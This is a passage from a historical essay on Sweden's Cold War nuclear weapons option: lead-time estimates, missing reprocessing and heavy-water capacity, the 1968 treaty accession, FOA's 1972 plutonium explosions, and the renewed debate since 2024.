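Larsson's estimate of six months is the most dramatic and the least credible. Jonter answers that Sweden would first have had to build a reprocessing plant and acquire enough uranium and heavy water not subject to international inspection. He adds that a first device would still have left Sweden short of the hundred it planned. He concedes that Sweden could technically have made a first device with enough weapons-grade plutonium.

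Six months might therefore be a fair guess for the last step, from plutonium to weapon, though even that may be too short. Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (part 2)* (2009), which draws on former FOA researchers, lists the work that remained. Besides the plutonium and the reprocessing plant, Sweden still had to finish the weapon design and build a metallurgical laboratory to turn plutonium into weapon parts.

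Jonter's own figure has a similar weakness. He says Sweden had an "advanced latent capability" by the mid-1960s, which in Meyer's scheme means a state could produce its first weapon within two years. Meyer reserved this category for states with practically everything except the weapons factory. A state on the plutonium route needed a suitable reactor and either a reprocessing plant or a "hot cell", a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Sweden had a heavy-water reactor at Ågesta, south of Stockholm, from 1963. AB Atomenergi also had a hot-cell laboratory at its research station in Studsvik, but used it to examine irradiated fuel and materials. Nothing in Jonter's studies suggests that the laboratory could have separated kilograms of plutonium.

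Jonter's only support for the two-year estimate is his general judgement that Sweden would probably have managed it technically, financially and organisationally. According to his own sources, the reprocessing plant alone would have taken about four years. His later wording, that Sweden could have produced weapons "within a few years", is easier to defend.

The planners' estimate of five and a half years is the best of these figures for the mid-1960s. They had costed a whole programme and knew which plants did not yet exist. They had a reason to overstate the lead time, because they were about to ask for money to shorten it, but turning two years into five and a half would have been a very large exaggeration. Arms Control Wonk gives a similar date, estimating that Sweden could have had a bomb in the early 1970s if it had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

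### The slowest chain

Dividing the work into four parts that can proceed in parallel makes estimates this far apart easier to understand. The first is knowledge, which includes the design, the calculations and the trained people. The second is a reactor, with uranium and heavy water that Sweden was free to use for weapons. The third is a reprocessing plant, and the fourth is an aircraft or missile to carry the weapon. The first usable weapon has to wait for the slowest part, so speeding up the others does not make it available sooner.

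Suppose Sweden had decided in mid-1965 to build a bomb and, for illustration, that FOA needed two more years to finish the design. The design would have been ready in 1967. The reprocessing plant would have taken four years and been ready in 1969. The plant would then have had to process the fuel, and FOA would have had to make the metal and assemble a weapon. The planners' five and a half years would have ended around the end of 1970. If the work that depended on the plant took longest, that leaves about eighteen months for these last steps, and the date would have been the same even if FOA had already finished the design in 1965.

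If FOA had stopped work in 1958, acquiring knowledge could have become the slowest part of the work toward a bomb. That year's device programme allowed seven years from approval to a prototype, although part of that time was for obtaining plutonium. Protection research helped ensure that a later government would not have to wait for its physicists. Its contribution to freedom of action was real but limited, because further research saved no time once another part of the work was slower.

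By the early 1960s Sweden's knowledge of how to build a bomb was well advanced. FOA and AB Atomenergi had planned a series of experiments in 1958 on the conditions for a chain reaction, but the second Geneva conference that year published most of what they needed. FOA also gained access to an IBM 7090, reputedly the most powerful computer in northern Europe, which made the calculations much easier. In 1962 the nuclear device group admitted that it could not describe the explosion in detail, but thought it understood the problem well enough to predict the result to some extent. According to Arms Control Wonk, the group also concluded that year that a nuclear test would be desirable but not necessary. Some of this confidence was untested, since nobody in Sweden had built such a weapon.

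FOA's research covered little of the material chain, as the small amount of plutonium it used shows. According to the registers that Jonter consulted, FOA used about 0.7 kilograms in all its work, roughly an eighth of what it thought a single weapon needed. Its 1957 plan had called for half a kilogram a week from the middle of 1961. At that rate, Sweden would have needed only about ten days to produce all the plutonium FOA ever used. FOA had also borrowed its plutonium from abroad, so its laboratory work did not give Sweden a source of its own.

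AB Atomenergi handled more, about 12.2 kilograms between 1963 and 1969 by Jonter's count. That total doesn't mean Sweden had enough for two weapons, because it adds up separate deliveries, nearly all from the United States and Britain, and some of the material went back before the rest arrived. Almost 11 kilograms came in 1969, after Sweden had signed the treaty. The earlier deliveries add up to about 1.5 kilograms.

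#### The missing reprocessing plant

Sweden knew how to build a reprocessing plant well before anyone was willing to pay for one. AB Atomenergi's chemists separated their first visible plutonium, 1.5 milligrams, in 1955. In June 1960 the head of its chemistry department, Erik Haeffner, estimated that planning would take nine months and construction about two and a half years, with a staff of 90. The Supreme Commander's working party allowed slightly longer in 1961, about four years. Either period would begin only once someone ordered the plant.

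In October 1960 representatives of FOA and AB Atomenergi discussed a plant for both civilian and military use, at a cost of 60 million kronor. Harry Brynielsson, AB Atomenergi's managing director, questioned whether the company should pay the whole cost. Magnusson replied that the defence forces would hardly pay 60 million either, though FOA could contribute to a pilot project. By April 1962 the company had a detailed preliminary study for a plant at Sannäs on the west coast. The price had risen to 116 million kronor, with running costs of 21 million a year.

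The Sannäs plant would have separated up to 270 kilograms of plutonium a year, far more than the 40 or 80 kilograms in FOA's 1957 plans. AB Atomenergi needed a large plant because a small one would not be profitable for civilian use. The civilian programme also had little reason to hurry. The nuclear device group thought the programme would not need its own plant before 1975, and Sweden was already a partner in a European plant at Mol in Belgium. In 1961 the Supreme Commander's working party warned that if Sweden waited to learn from Mol, as civilian planners would want, its own plant could not be ready before 1968 or 1969.

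The company bought land at Sannäs but never built there. The studies and the site had probably shortened the lead time by some months, because a later government would not have had to start from scratch, but construction would still have taken years.

#### Heavy water that Sweden could use

Obtaining heavy water required less construction but more negotiation. In 1959 AB Atomenergi held 36 tonnes, 26 from the United States and 10 from Norway. The company classed all of it as free of inspection. The American heavy water carried no specific restriction, but using it for weapons would have gone against the 1956 cooperation agreement. By 1962 the stock was 50 tonnes, and military planners thought a weapons programme would need 50 more. They doubted that Norway could supply all of it but expected to get the rest without undue delay.

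The alternative was to make heavy water at home. In October 1960 Brynielsson told FOA that there was no civilian need for a heavy-water plant, since the United States would sell heavy water for peaceful use much more cheaply. If Sweden built a plant, it would be for weapons. The company abandoned its pilot plant at Kvarntorp in 1961.

Between 1959 and 1968 Sweden bought a great deal of heavy water without getting any closer to a supply it could use for a bomb. According to Jonter's study of AB Atomenergi, the company had 202 tonnes by 1968, more than five times its 1959 stock, but about 164 tonnes were American water for Marviken and under American inspection. The remaining 38 tonnes almost exactly matched the 1959 stock. Some 25 of these were also American, so only about 13 tonnes came from Norway, the Netherlands or an unknown source. The figures are a rough guide to the national stock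 because they may leave out water in the Ågesta reactor, which the state power company Vattenfall ran from 1965.

Doubling FOA's research staff would not have changed this. Protection research shortened the work on design, calculation and plutonium chemistry, and the studies FOA ordered from AB Atomenergi, whether permitted or not, shortened the planning of plants. But a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a stock of unrestricted heavy water required investment or a foreign supplier's consent, and the military had relied on the civilian programme to provide most of them.

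### Why the option shrank

#### Cheap uranium and the Marviken reactor

The civilian programme originally aimed to make Sweden self-sufficient, with its own uranium, heavy-water reactors and reprocessing. At the end of the 1950s the United States sharply cut the price of enriched uranium. Enriched fuel suits light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a moderator. Weapons-grade material is harder to get from their used fuel, and American fuel came with the same peaceful-use promise Sweden had given in 1956.

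In 1959 a study for the Swedish government's atomic energy delegation found that domestic uranium would cost 70 per cent more than American uranium. Most of the delegation still wanted to go ahead with the mine and mill at Ranstad to make Sweden self-sufficient. Ranstad opened in 1965, as the need for it was disappearing. In 1966 the United States guaranteed uranium for Sweden's first six power reactors until 1996, and Sweden promised to use it only for peaceful purposes.

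The United States may have cut the price to stop countries like Sweden from building a bomb, but this is less certain. Rydberg raised the suspicion with Seaborg in their 1963 conversation, and Seaborg denied any political motive. Jonter left the question open in 2001, but in his 2019 article he states that the United States lowered the price to constrain the spread of weapons. A political motive is plausible, because the American government had decided by 1960 to oppose a Swedish bomb. But the United States was also trying to sell reactors and fuel, which gave it commercial reasons for low prices. The effect in Sweden was the same either way, because private industry had no interest in paying more for a fuel whose main advantage was military.

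This hurt the weapons plans most at Marviken. In 1962 the nuclear device group had chosen the reactor as the best source of plutonium, provided Sweden could find unrestricted heavy water and build a reprocessing plant. Its engineers had designed it to be refueled without shutting down, which is useful for making weapons plutonium. But Peter Margen, who managed AB Atomenergi's reactor projects, recalled that their reasons were purely economic. According to the recollections that Arms Control Wonk quotes, managers mentioned the possible military value but never made it a requirement.

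Marviken's design did not have to meet any military requirement, so the engineers could change it for civilian reasons. They wanted the reactor to produce hotter steam, which would make it more efficient, but judged that too risky with natural uranium. In 1964 AB Atomenergi ordered 40 tonnes of slightly enriched uranium from Britain. The heavy water came from the United States, and both materials came with foreign controls. Military planners considered switching back to natural uranium later, but expected delays, higher costs and an American complaint that Sweden had misled its suppliers. The reactor never went into operation.

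Technically, Sweden should still have been able to build a bomb after losing Marviken. AB Atomenergi had said since 1958 that a separate military reactor would be better and cheaper, and its last study for FOA, in March 1964, repeated this. On paper, the bomb had become quicker to build and cheaper. In 1965, planners estimated that a hundred weapons, including carriers, tests and development, would cost 1,950 million kronor, down from 2,200 million in 1963.

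Sweden could no longer prepare for a bomb without deciding to build one. While the long production chains belonged to a civilian programme, the government could let them grow and truthfully say it had made no choice. A reactor used only to make weapons plutonium would have needed its own budget and a vote in parliament. Jonter concludes that there were still alternatives, but that each had economic, technical and political drawbacks that politicians were unwilling to accept.

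#### The armed services and the public

The military had also become less eager for nuclear weapons. In 1962 the nuclear device group had calculated that a hundred weapons would take about 5 per cent of the defence budget if Sweden bought them between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7 per cent over a longer period. It thought this would hardly affect other weapon systems. But according to Jonter, the army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. Each service therefore had reason to prefer weapons it was certain to get.

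The Kennedy administration was also moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with large-scale nuclear strikes at the start of a war, and Swedish planners began to reconsider how useful their own nuclear weapons would be. Some officers seem to have believed that the United States would protect Sweden anyway. A 1960 document of the American National Security Council envisaged American aid to Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response, but Jonter finds no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government about this. Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, calls it "a most astonishing logic" that Sweden felt sheltered by an alliance it had not joined. The assumption was risky for a neutral country, but it made it easier for officers and the Conservatives to give up the bomb.

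In 1965 the Supreme Commander told the government that the nuclear decision was a political matter and asked only for money to continue research. By then the politics had turned against a bomb. Polls showed support falling from 40 per cent in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965, when 69 per cent were against and 14 per cent were unsure. Thorsson's women's federation, the churches and a campaign founded by writers and academics in 1958 had argued against the bomb. Sweden had also become active in disarmament talks at the United Nations and in Geneva.

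Erlander had changed his mind well before the last of these polls. In 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. From then on, Erlander no longer wanted to use the option that freedom of action preserved, but he kept it open. This held his party together and left room for a change of circumstances. However, lead time is counted from a decision to build a bomb, and by 1965 it was hard to see who would make that decision.

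#### The refusal of 1966

By 1965 the military understood which steps towards a bomb were holding it up. At meetings in March and May the chiefs noted that the civilian programme no longer took any account of weapons. They wanted to extend freedom of action to cover project planning, design work and stocks of raw materials, so that Sweden could move faster after a decision to build the bomb. The papers for the March meeting gave heavy water as an example. In May the chiefs estimated that the necessary construction work and storage would cost 50 million kronor, less than 3 per cent of the cost of the full programme. Stockpiling heavy water would have saved time on steps that more protection research at FOA could not speed up.

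In late autumn the chief of the defence staff asked FOA to draw up matching research plans. He added that if the government refused, it might have to consider whether to cut the research or keep it at its existing level. The government rejected FOA's plan in the 1966 budget, and parliament agreed.

Jonter treats this as the point at which Sweden abandoned its weapons plans in practice, more than two years before it signed the treaty. Cole also dates the retreat to the mid-1960s. The refusal did not reduce Sweden's knowledge or immediately change its lead time. But without preparation the lead time would no longer fall, and it was likely to rise as the civilian programme moved to light water.

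In 1966 and 1967, when Marviken was in trouble, a few officers still looked for an alternative, and the military drew up preliminary plans for a crash programme at Ågesta. This would have required replacing the reactor's American heavy water with Norwegian. The plans were not carried out, and even if they had been, Sweden would have had no plant to separate the plutonium. The share of FOA's research that went to nuclear weapons fell from 26.5 per cent in 1965/66 to 20 per cent in 1967/68. At a planning conference in March 1967, seventeen months before Sweden signed the treaty, FOA's planners were already treating freedom of action as obsolete.

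## What continued after 1968

In its 1968 defence bill, the government stated that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, a view FOA's planners already held, and parliament agreed. Jonter points out that a later parliament could have reversed this decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made that much harder. Yet FOA kept working with plutonium until 1972, and near the end it carried out ten conventional explosions involving small amounts of the metal. When the explosions became public in 1985, critics concluded that Sweden had kept the option of building a bomb quickly for years after promising not to build one.

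### What Sweden promised

Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968 and ratified it on 9 January 1970. The treaty came into force that March, once enough countries had ratified it.

Some accounts give a different date for Sweden's signature. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, gives 1972 in its summary of Cole's *Atomic Bombast* (1996). *The Swedish Nuclear Strategy*, by the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, gives 1970, the year of ratification. The 1972 date may come from confusion with the end of FOA's plutonium work that year, where both Forssberg and Jonter end their histories. The treaty already bound Sweden when FOA carried out the ten explosions, but the 1972 date would make them look like the last experiments of a country still free to build a bomb.

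A country that joins the treaty without nuclear weapons promises not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in manufacturing them. The treaty does not define "manufacture" and has no rule on research as such. On a narrow reading, manufacture begins when someone makes a weapon or a part of one, while on a wide reading it includes any step a state takes in order to get a weapon. Protection research is lawful on either reading as long as protection is its real purpose, so Sweden still faced much the same difficulty as it had with the word "directly" in the 1958 bill. But the Swedish government could no longer relax the rule by leaving a sentence out of a directive.

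Members without nuclear weapons must also accept international inspection of the nuclear material in their civilian programmes. This probably affected Sweden's lead time more than the ban on manufacture did, because the military's plans had depended on materials not subject to inspection. Once the treaty applied, Sweden could not use a reactor to make plutonium for weapons without breaking or leaving it.

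A member can withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty's initial term was 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it.

Sweden had done a good deal to bring about such a treaty. According to Johan Bergenäs's account for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Swedish proposal on 4 December 1961 that asked the Secretary-General to find out on what conditions countries without nuclear weapons would agree to do without them. The Supreme Commander's nuclear device group was then about two months from finishing its plan for a hundred Swedish weapons.

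### What FOA stopped and what it kept

Jonter's 2001 study is the main source for the wind-down. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate commissioned it and planned to submit it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the treaty's inspections, as evidence that weapons research had ended. Jonter insists that the conclusions are his alone. His evidence for these years comes mostly from FOA's annual reports and official registers of nuclear material. The registers are good evidence about quantities, but the annual reports are weaker because FOA was describing its own work.

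The 1968 bill mainly ended the design side of FOA's research, so FOA must have been doing some design work before then. Forssberg's reading of the 1958 bill would excuse this. But once Sweden no longer wanted the option, FOA could easily tell which parts of the programme had served it, although the Social Democratic committee of 1959 had thought it impossible to separate protection clearly from design.

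Starting in 1968, FOA deliberately moved people and equipment from nuclear weapons work into materials research, and in 1970 it turned its nuclear chemistry department into a materials department. In 1971 it renamed Department 4, which had housed the protection research, "A-skyddsteknik" (atomic protection engineering). At a conference in January 1972 the department noted that its share of FOA's budget had fallen from 22 to 15 per cent since 1968/69.

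That is a fall of about a third, and Jonter says the number of staff fell even more sharply. The missing third is not a reliable measure of what it cost to keep the option open, because FOA was also going through general budget cuts, and moving chemists to another department lowers one department's share even if they keep all their knowledge. The total also understates the fall in the remaining work, because some protection research grew after 1968, especially on the blast and heat of nuclear explosions.

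FOA reported for the fiscal year 1971/72 that it had completely shut down its experimental plutonium work at Ursvik. It had decontaminated every room in the laboratories, and the Swedish Radiation Protection Institute had inspected them.

FOA kept some nuclear material, including two grams of plutonium that it sent to the physics department at Uppsala University in April 1986. It had 20 kilograms of natural uranium until the same year, and 110 kilograms of depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, from 1971 to 1985. It also had seven kilograms of heavy water, which it later poured down the drain. Most oddly, it acquired 81 grams of highly enriched uranium in 1971, after ratification, and disposed of it the next year. Jonter finds all this unremarkable because protection research needed small samples. The amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium are consistent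 with his view, since a bomb takes kilograms.

Much of the research FOA continued had little to do with bombs. Bertilsson (2022), in *Den radioaktiva vetenskapen* ("The radioactive science"), traces FOA's research on radioactivity through the agency's magazine. In the 1960s FOA's scientists studied how radioactive substances spread through plants, animals and people. They also measured radioactivity in air and rain at stations, including ones at Lycksele and Kiruna in the north. These measurements could help check whether countries were obeying the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. From the late 1960s FOA applied the same knowledge to nuclear power and the environment. Bertilsson used only published material and warns that this may exaggerate the civilian side, because most of the secret research was probably military.

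Research on protection alone could look strategically important to the people doing it. Arne Nelson, who headed research in one of FOA's departments, argued in 1967 that the first country to develop an effective drug against radiation would gain a big lead in the arms race and might even upset the balance of power. A country whose soldiers could survive fallout would have less to fear from using nuclear weapons. Nelson's claim was speculative, and no such drug upset the balance, but his reasoning applies to protection research even when no one is designing a bomb.

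FOA found a new use for its weapons knowledge in disarmament. Its staff had already advised the Swedish delegation in Geneva in the mid-1960s. In its research programme for 1972/73, FOA listed support for Swedish foreign policy in disarmament talks as one of the goals of nuclear weapons research, along with protection and the environment. Many of the researchers moved into disarmament work. In 1983 FOA experts helped to draft a treaty proposal that Sweden presented in Geneva, and in the 1990s they helped to set up a station in eastern Russia that monitors airborne radioactivity.

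FOA also continued to study nuclear weapons so that it could tell the armed forces what they might face. It did extensive work on the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics. It also investigated how plutonium weapons age in storage, which would interest both a country with a secret arsenal and one trying to judge whether a neighbour's old warheads still worked. Nobody seriously suspects that Sweden had an arsenal. The storage research seems incriminating only when considered apart from FOA's other work, which by then included no plutonium laboratory and no plans for weapons.

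### The ten explosions

The plutonium explosions are the best evidence for the claim that protection research kept the path to a bomb open. According to the Los Angeles Times, FOA confirmed in April 1985 that it had carried out ten such explosions in 1972 to study how conventional explosives affect plutonium. It said the plutonium itself had not detonated and described the explosions as part of government-approved research into protecting Sweden against nuclear weapons.

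Folkkampanjen, a severe critic, agrees that the experiments released no energy from splitting atoms, so they were not nuclear tests. The dispute is about why FOA wanted the results.

In the statement the newspaper reported, FOA did not say what danger it had in mind, but a plausible protective reason is the risk of an accident with a nuclear weapon. The conventional explosives in these weapons can go off and scatter plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion, as happened when American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. A country between two nuclear alliances might well want to know what such an accident would do.

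Folkkampanjen says instead that FOA mainly wanted data on the behaviour of plutonium itself, which the United States would not share, and that such experiments are the last stage before a country explodes a bomb. It adds that some people in Sweden feared at the time that theirs would be one of the few European countries without nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk also treats experiments with plutonium and explosives as part of the work on a Swedish weapon. It does not date them, and it places the weapons work at Grindsjön, south of Stockholm, while Folkkampanjen places the ten explosions at Ursvik, north of the city. The two accounts may therefore describe different experiments.

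The sources also disagree about other basic facts:

| Question | FOA and the official accounts | Folkkampanjen |
|---|---|---|
| When? | 1972 | From 1971 to February 1972 |
| What grade of plutonium? | Below weapons grade, by FOA's own criteria (Forssberg, on FOA's plutonium in general) | Weapons grade |
| How much plutonium did FOA have? | About 600 grams between 1960 and 1967 (Jonter, from the registers) | No more than 110 grams, a figure it attributes to the defence ministry |

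Jonter dates the end of FOA's plutonium experiments to 1972, and the laboratory closed in the fiscal year that ended that June, so the accounts agree on when the work stopped. In either version, every explosion came after Sweden had ratified the treaty.

The plutonium's grade is harder to settle. Folkkampanjen says that FOA had imported the plutonium from France and Britain in the late 1950s and early 1960s. If so, it was part of the same stock that Forssberg examined, and the two accounts of its grade cannot both be right. Forssberg is the better source because he had access to the archive and Folkkampanjen gives no basis for its description, although he was applying a standard that FOA had set for itself. The treaty does not distinguish between grades, so the answer would be evidence of FOA's intentions but would not decide whether the explosions were lawful.

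The two plutonium figures may not conflict, because the ministry could have meant only what was available for these experiments. Both are far below the 6 kilograms that FOA had assumed for one weapon.

The critics are probably right that the results would have been useful to a weapons designer. Their claim that this was the last stage before a bomb is much weaker. The former FOA researchers Arms Control Wonk relied on thought a good deal of work remained. It would also be strange for a government on the verge of a bomb to close its only laboratory for plutonium metal experiments within months.

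Judging by the timing, FOA's scientists may have been finishing experiments they had planned in the 1960s, before they lost the laboratory, though this is only a guess. If so, FOA's explanation was incomplete, because the experiments came from a programme that Forssberg said had the secondary motive of preserving the weapons option. But the critics would also be wrong to see the experiments as a sign of what Sweden intended in 1972.

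Jonter's chapter on these years does not mention the explosions. It reports the laboratory's closure and the leftover grams of material, then moves on to disarmament. The omission is surprising in a study meant to assure international inspectors that Sweden had accounted for its past, especially as the explosions had been public knowledge for sixteen years.

The explosions probably did not break the treaty. On a narrow reading of "manufacture" they were lawful, because FOA made neither a weapon nor a part of one. On a broad reading the answer depends on their purpose, and no one has produced a Swedish plan from after 1968 to build a weapon. Still, two years after Sweden ratified the treaty, FOA had shown that it could collect data of interest to a weapons designer, with government approval and under the name of protection.

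### How long the path was by 1972

FOA's 1965 study was its last report to the Supreme Commander on how Sweden could make nuclear weapons, so there is no official estimate of the lead time in 1972. We can still check what resources a government would have had if it had changed its mind that year.

| What a bomb required | What Sweden had in 1972 |
|---|---|
| Design knowledge | FOA's reports, and scientists who were moving to other work |
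| Swedish uranium | About 200 tonnes extracted at Ranstad, which had closed in 1969 |
| A reactor | Ågesta, running on American heavy water until it closed in 1974; Marviken, finished in 1968 but never loaded with fuel |
| Separated plutonium | No plant to produce it, and no project to build one |
| A laboratory to work the metal | Ursvik, closed and decontaminated |
| Aircraft | Attack aircraft that engineers could have adapted |

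The last plans for a reprocessing plant ended in 1970, when the council at Sannäs threatened a veto. Folkkampanjen partly credits local protest, while Arms Control Wonk suspects that the real reason was the collapse of the Marviken reactor project. A government that decided to build nuclear weapons in 1972 would therefore have needed about four years to build a plant before it could separate its first kilogram of plutonium. It would also have had to replace Ågesta's heavy water, rebuild the laboratory, recall the scientists, and either leave the treaty or break it.

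Protection research kept a large body of weapons knowledge in Sweden until the early 1970s, and the explosions may have added to it. But because the country had stopped paying for the plants, building a weapon would probably have taken longer than the five and a half years that planners had estimated in 1965.

### An ending or a pause

In November 1994 Steve Coll published an article in the *Washington Post* headlined "Neutral Sweden Quietly Keeps Nuclear Option Open". Cole made a similar case two years later in *Atomic Bombast*. He counted Sweden among the "virtual" nuclear weapon states, which have the knowledge and technology to build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to. In his view Sweden's decision was "more of a moratorium than an eternal ban", and the important question was which circumstances might lead Sweden to reverse it.

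"Moratorium" was a partly accurate description of the treaty when Coll was writing, because the first 25 years were nearly over and the members did not agree to extend the treaty indefinitely until May 1995. But every member has the same right to withdraw, so the legal position does not make Sweden a special case. Cole's argument therefore depends on what Sweden could still do.

On that point his account overstates Sweden's technical capability. The Stimson Center's summary describes Sweden as having everything in place to become a nuclear weapon state by the late 1950s, when the country had one small research reactor and no way to separate plutonium in quantity. The summary is more convincing when it distinguishes the technical ability to build a bomb from the political will to do so, and attributes Sweden's restraint to politics.

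Tor Larsson (not the journalist Christer Larsson) challenged Cole in "Reinterpreting the Bombast", published in *The Washington Quarterly* in 1997. Jonter also rejects the idea of a mere pause. He writes that the possibility of a Swedish bomb had "completely disappeared" when Sweden ratified the treaty. The historian Björn Lundberg (2026), in *Så påverkar Sveriges kärnvapenplaner från kalla kriget dagens försvar* ("How Sweden's Cold War nuclear weapons plans affect today's defence"), dates the end of that possibility slightly earlier, to the signature in 1968.

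Jonter and Lundberg are right about policy, but "completely disappeared" goes too far, since a treaty with an exit clause cannot make a weapon impossible. Sweden might still have had a latent capability in the 1990s under Meyer's broad definition, with its six-year limit, but it never had one under the stricter definition, which requires working enrichment or reprocessing. Meeting either definition would not show that anyone was hedging, because Cole would also have needed evidence that Swedish governments after 1970 kept the capability on purpose. Those governments visibly gave up the reactors, the mine and the laboratory but kept the experts, for whom they had other work.

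The Ågesta reactor shows how a closed facility can look more usable than it is. The nuclear inspectorate had given assurances that nobody could run the reactor without a large investment, but visitors told Arms Control Wonk in 2009 that the place felt as if the operators had just gone for coffee. The argument in Sweden was over whether to demolish the reactor or preserve it as cultural heritage.

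Some old plutonium also remained. Most of the plutonium in Ågesta's fuel had gone to Britain, but Arms Control Wonk reported in 2009 that some was still in Sweden, though not enough for a weapon. In March 2012 Sweden sent a little over three kilograms of plutonium left from its early nuclear research to the United States, which was collecting such material worldwide to prevent theft or misuse. This was about half of what FOA had once assumed one bomb would need. The amount is too small to prove much about Sweden's intentions, but a government that wanted to keep an option open would have had a reason to hold on to it.

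### The debate since 2024

Sweden joined NATO in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and nuclear weapons became a political issue there again, with protection research among the first subjects raised. In May that year, Ian Anthony of FOI, the agency that succeeded FOA in 2001, and the Finnish professor Stefan Forss called for more of this research in *Nuclear weapons related research in Finland and Sweden*. They used the old word *skyddsforskning* and complained that the tradition was almost entirely forgotten in the current debate.

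They argued that resilience helps deterrence. If Russia believes that a small nuclear strike would frighten its neighbours into giving way, a population that can withstand such a strike makes the threat less useful. They also pointed to the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which Swedish and Finnish authorities handled well because both countries had trained physicists and a network for detecting radiation. Finland stopped funding its technical research on nuclear weapons in 2005. They wrote that Sweden never abandoned serious nuclear research after the Cold War and kept its expertise at a very high international level.

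Anthony and Forss presented this continuity as an asset for defence and arms control, but someone who shared Cole's suspicions could cite it as evidence of a nuclear weapons option. FOI describes itself as the national centre of expertise on the technical aspects of nuclear weapons, and says its purpose is to help Sweden be better prepared for a nuclear attack.

Others have called for an actual weapon. Johan Wennström proposed in a Swedish column that the country revive its 1960s nuclear weapons programme, and later wrote in the *Spectator* that people had considered the idea almost too bizarre to discuss. He thought opinion was moving his way, but the most popular alternative he described was French or British protection for the whole European Union. In October 2025, after press reports that some politicians wanted to restart the programme, the Supreme Commander, Michael Claesson, told Allen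 (2025), in *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*, that Sweden had ended it in the 1960s and that "there is no plan to restart that right now". He added that NATO's deterrence made any other nuclear arrangement unnecessary.

*Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (Gotkowska, 2026) reports that an article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* on 10 January 2026 set off an intense debate about a Swedish or Nordic bomb. The article questioned whether Sweden could rely on the United States and raised concerns about who might come to power in France and Britain. It listed Sweden's old weapons programme among the country's qualifications for leading the discussion. Later that month the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, confirmed that Sweden was talking to France and Britain about extending their nuclear protection. In early February Claesson said that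 Europe should consider developing its own deterrent to depend less on the United States. This went further than his October statement, although he was not proposing a Swedish weapon.

Gotkowska finds no political or public support for a national nuclear weapon. In a January 2026 survey by the polling company Novus, 68 per cent of Swedes opposed one and 17 per cent supported it. In 1965 the figures were 69 and 17 per cent. The questions may have differed, but the balance of opinion is almost the same after sixty years and a war in Europe. Headlines have sometimes overstated the prospect of a Swedish weapon. In August 2026 the Ukrainian site DSnews summarised a Bloomberg article under the headline that Sweden could become a nuclear state because of Russia.

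The argument returned to parliament in November 2026, when the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) helped organise a meeting there on what happens if deterrence fails. Jonter spoke, as did SIPRI researcher Tytti Erästö, who told members that nuclear deterrence was unsustainable as a security strategy and brought risks for Sweden (SIPRI, 2026).

Sweden today has three nuclear power plants and a factory at Västerås that makes reactor fuel, but it does not enrich uranium. More protection research of the kind Anthony and Forss want would teach Swedish scientists more about nuclear weapons and their effects, but it would not give the country plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a Swedish government that wanted a bomb would have to obtain first.

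## Who knew, and how it came out

Swedes argued openly for years about whether to build a bomb, while FOA's studies of how to build one were secret. An option can be hidden in three senses. A government can keep the work itself secret. It can admit to the work but keep its purpose secret. Or it can leave the purpose deniable, so that outsiders know or guess it but the government has another explanation that the visible evidence does not rule out. Whether Sweden's option was hidden, and in which sense, differed between parliament, the public and the United States, and changed over time.

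### Parliament and the public

Until 1954 the work itself was secret. According to Jonter (1999), in *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* ("Sweden, the USA and nuclear energy"), officials maintained in those years that FOA did only protection research. This was untrue because FOA had completed studies in 1948 and 1953 of how to make a Swedish bomb. Officials were already describing FOA's work as protection research years before parliament made that the rule.

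The Supreme Commander's 1954 defence plan made it public that the military wanted a bomb. From 1958 newspaper readers also knew that the government was keeping the choice open. They could not tell how far FOA's studies had gone, who had ordered them or what a Swedish weapon would cost.

The reactors, by contrast, were public from the start. The king attended the opening of R1, and postcards of it were printed. Arms Control Wonk observes that descriptions of Sweden's nuclear plants imply a connection with the military programme but never state it, and sometimes deny it. The denials were easy because the plants had a real civilian purpose.

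Members of parliament knew a little more than newspaper readers. They knew from the budget debates that the government had refused FOA money for design research, and could reasonably have concluded that nobody was working out the cost of a Swedish bomb. The open refusals probably made it harder to suspect that FOA had secretly ordered a study of weapons-grade plutonium from AB Atomenergi.

A standing committee could see secret papers, but most members of parliament never saw them. This may explain why Larsson wrote that parliament did not know the history, while Forssberg concluded that the government had kept parliament informed.

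According to Jonter's summary, Larsson also claimed that the inner circle had kept information even from parts of the government, which Forssberg denied. The defence ministry must have known a good deal, because its head approved FOA's research programme, but other ministers may have known much less.

### What the Americans knew

The United States learned more about Swedish intentions than most members of the Swedish parliament did, largely because Swedes told American officials. In the autumn of 1954 Howard Robinson, an official at the American embassy in Paris, visited Sweden and talked to his old friend Magnusson, FOA's head of physics. Magnusson said that Sweden lacked the research resources to make nuclear weapons and had three options. It could take people from other industries at great cost, make a secret agreement for rapid Western help, or buy a few weapons from the West. Robinson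 reported that several Swedish decision makers preferred to buy.

Malte Jacobsson, who chaired the Swedish government's Atomic Committee, asked Lewis Strauss, then head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, how the United States would receive a proposal to buy perhaps 25 bombs. Strauss answered that American law forbade such a sale. In December 1956 the Swedish ambassador, Erik Boheman, reported home on a talk with John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, and Admiral Radford, the most senior American military officer. Boheman had told them that Sweden was convinced it could make atomic weapons itself, though this would take money, time and unnecessary experiments, and that it had not decided to do so.

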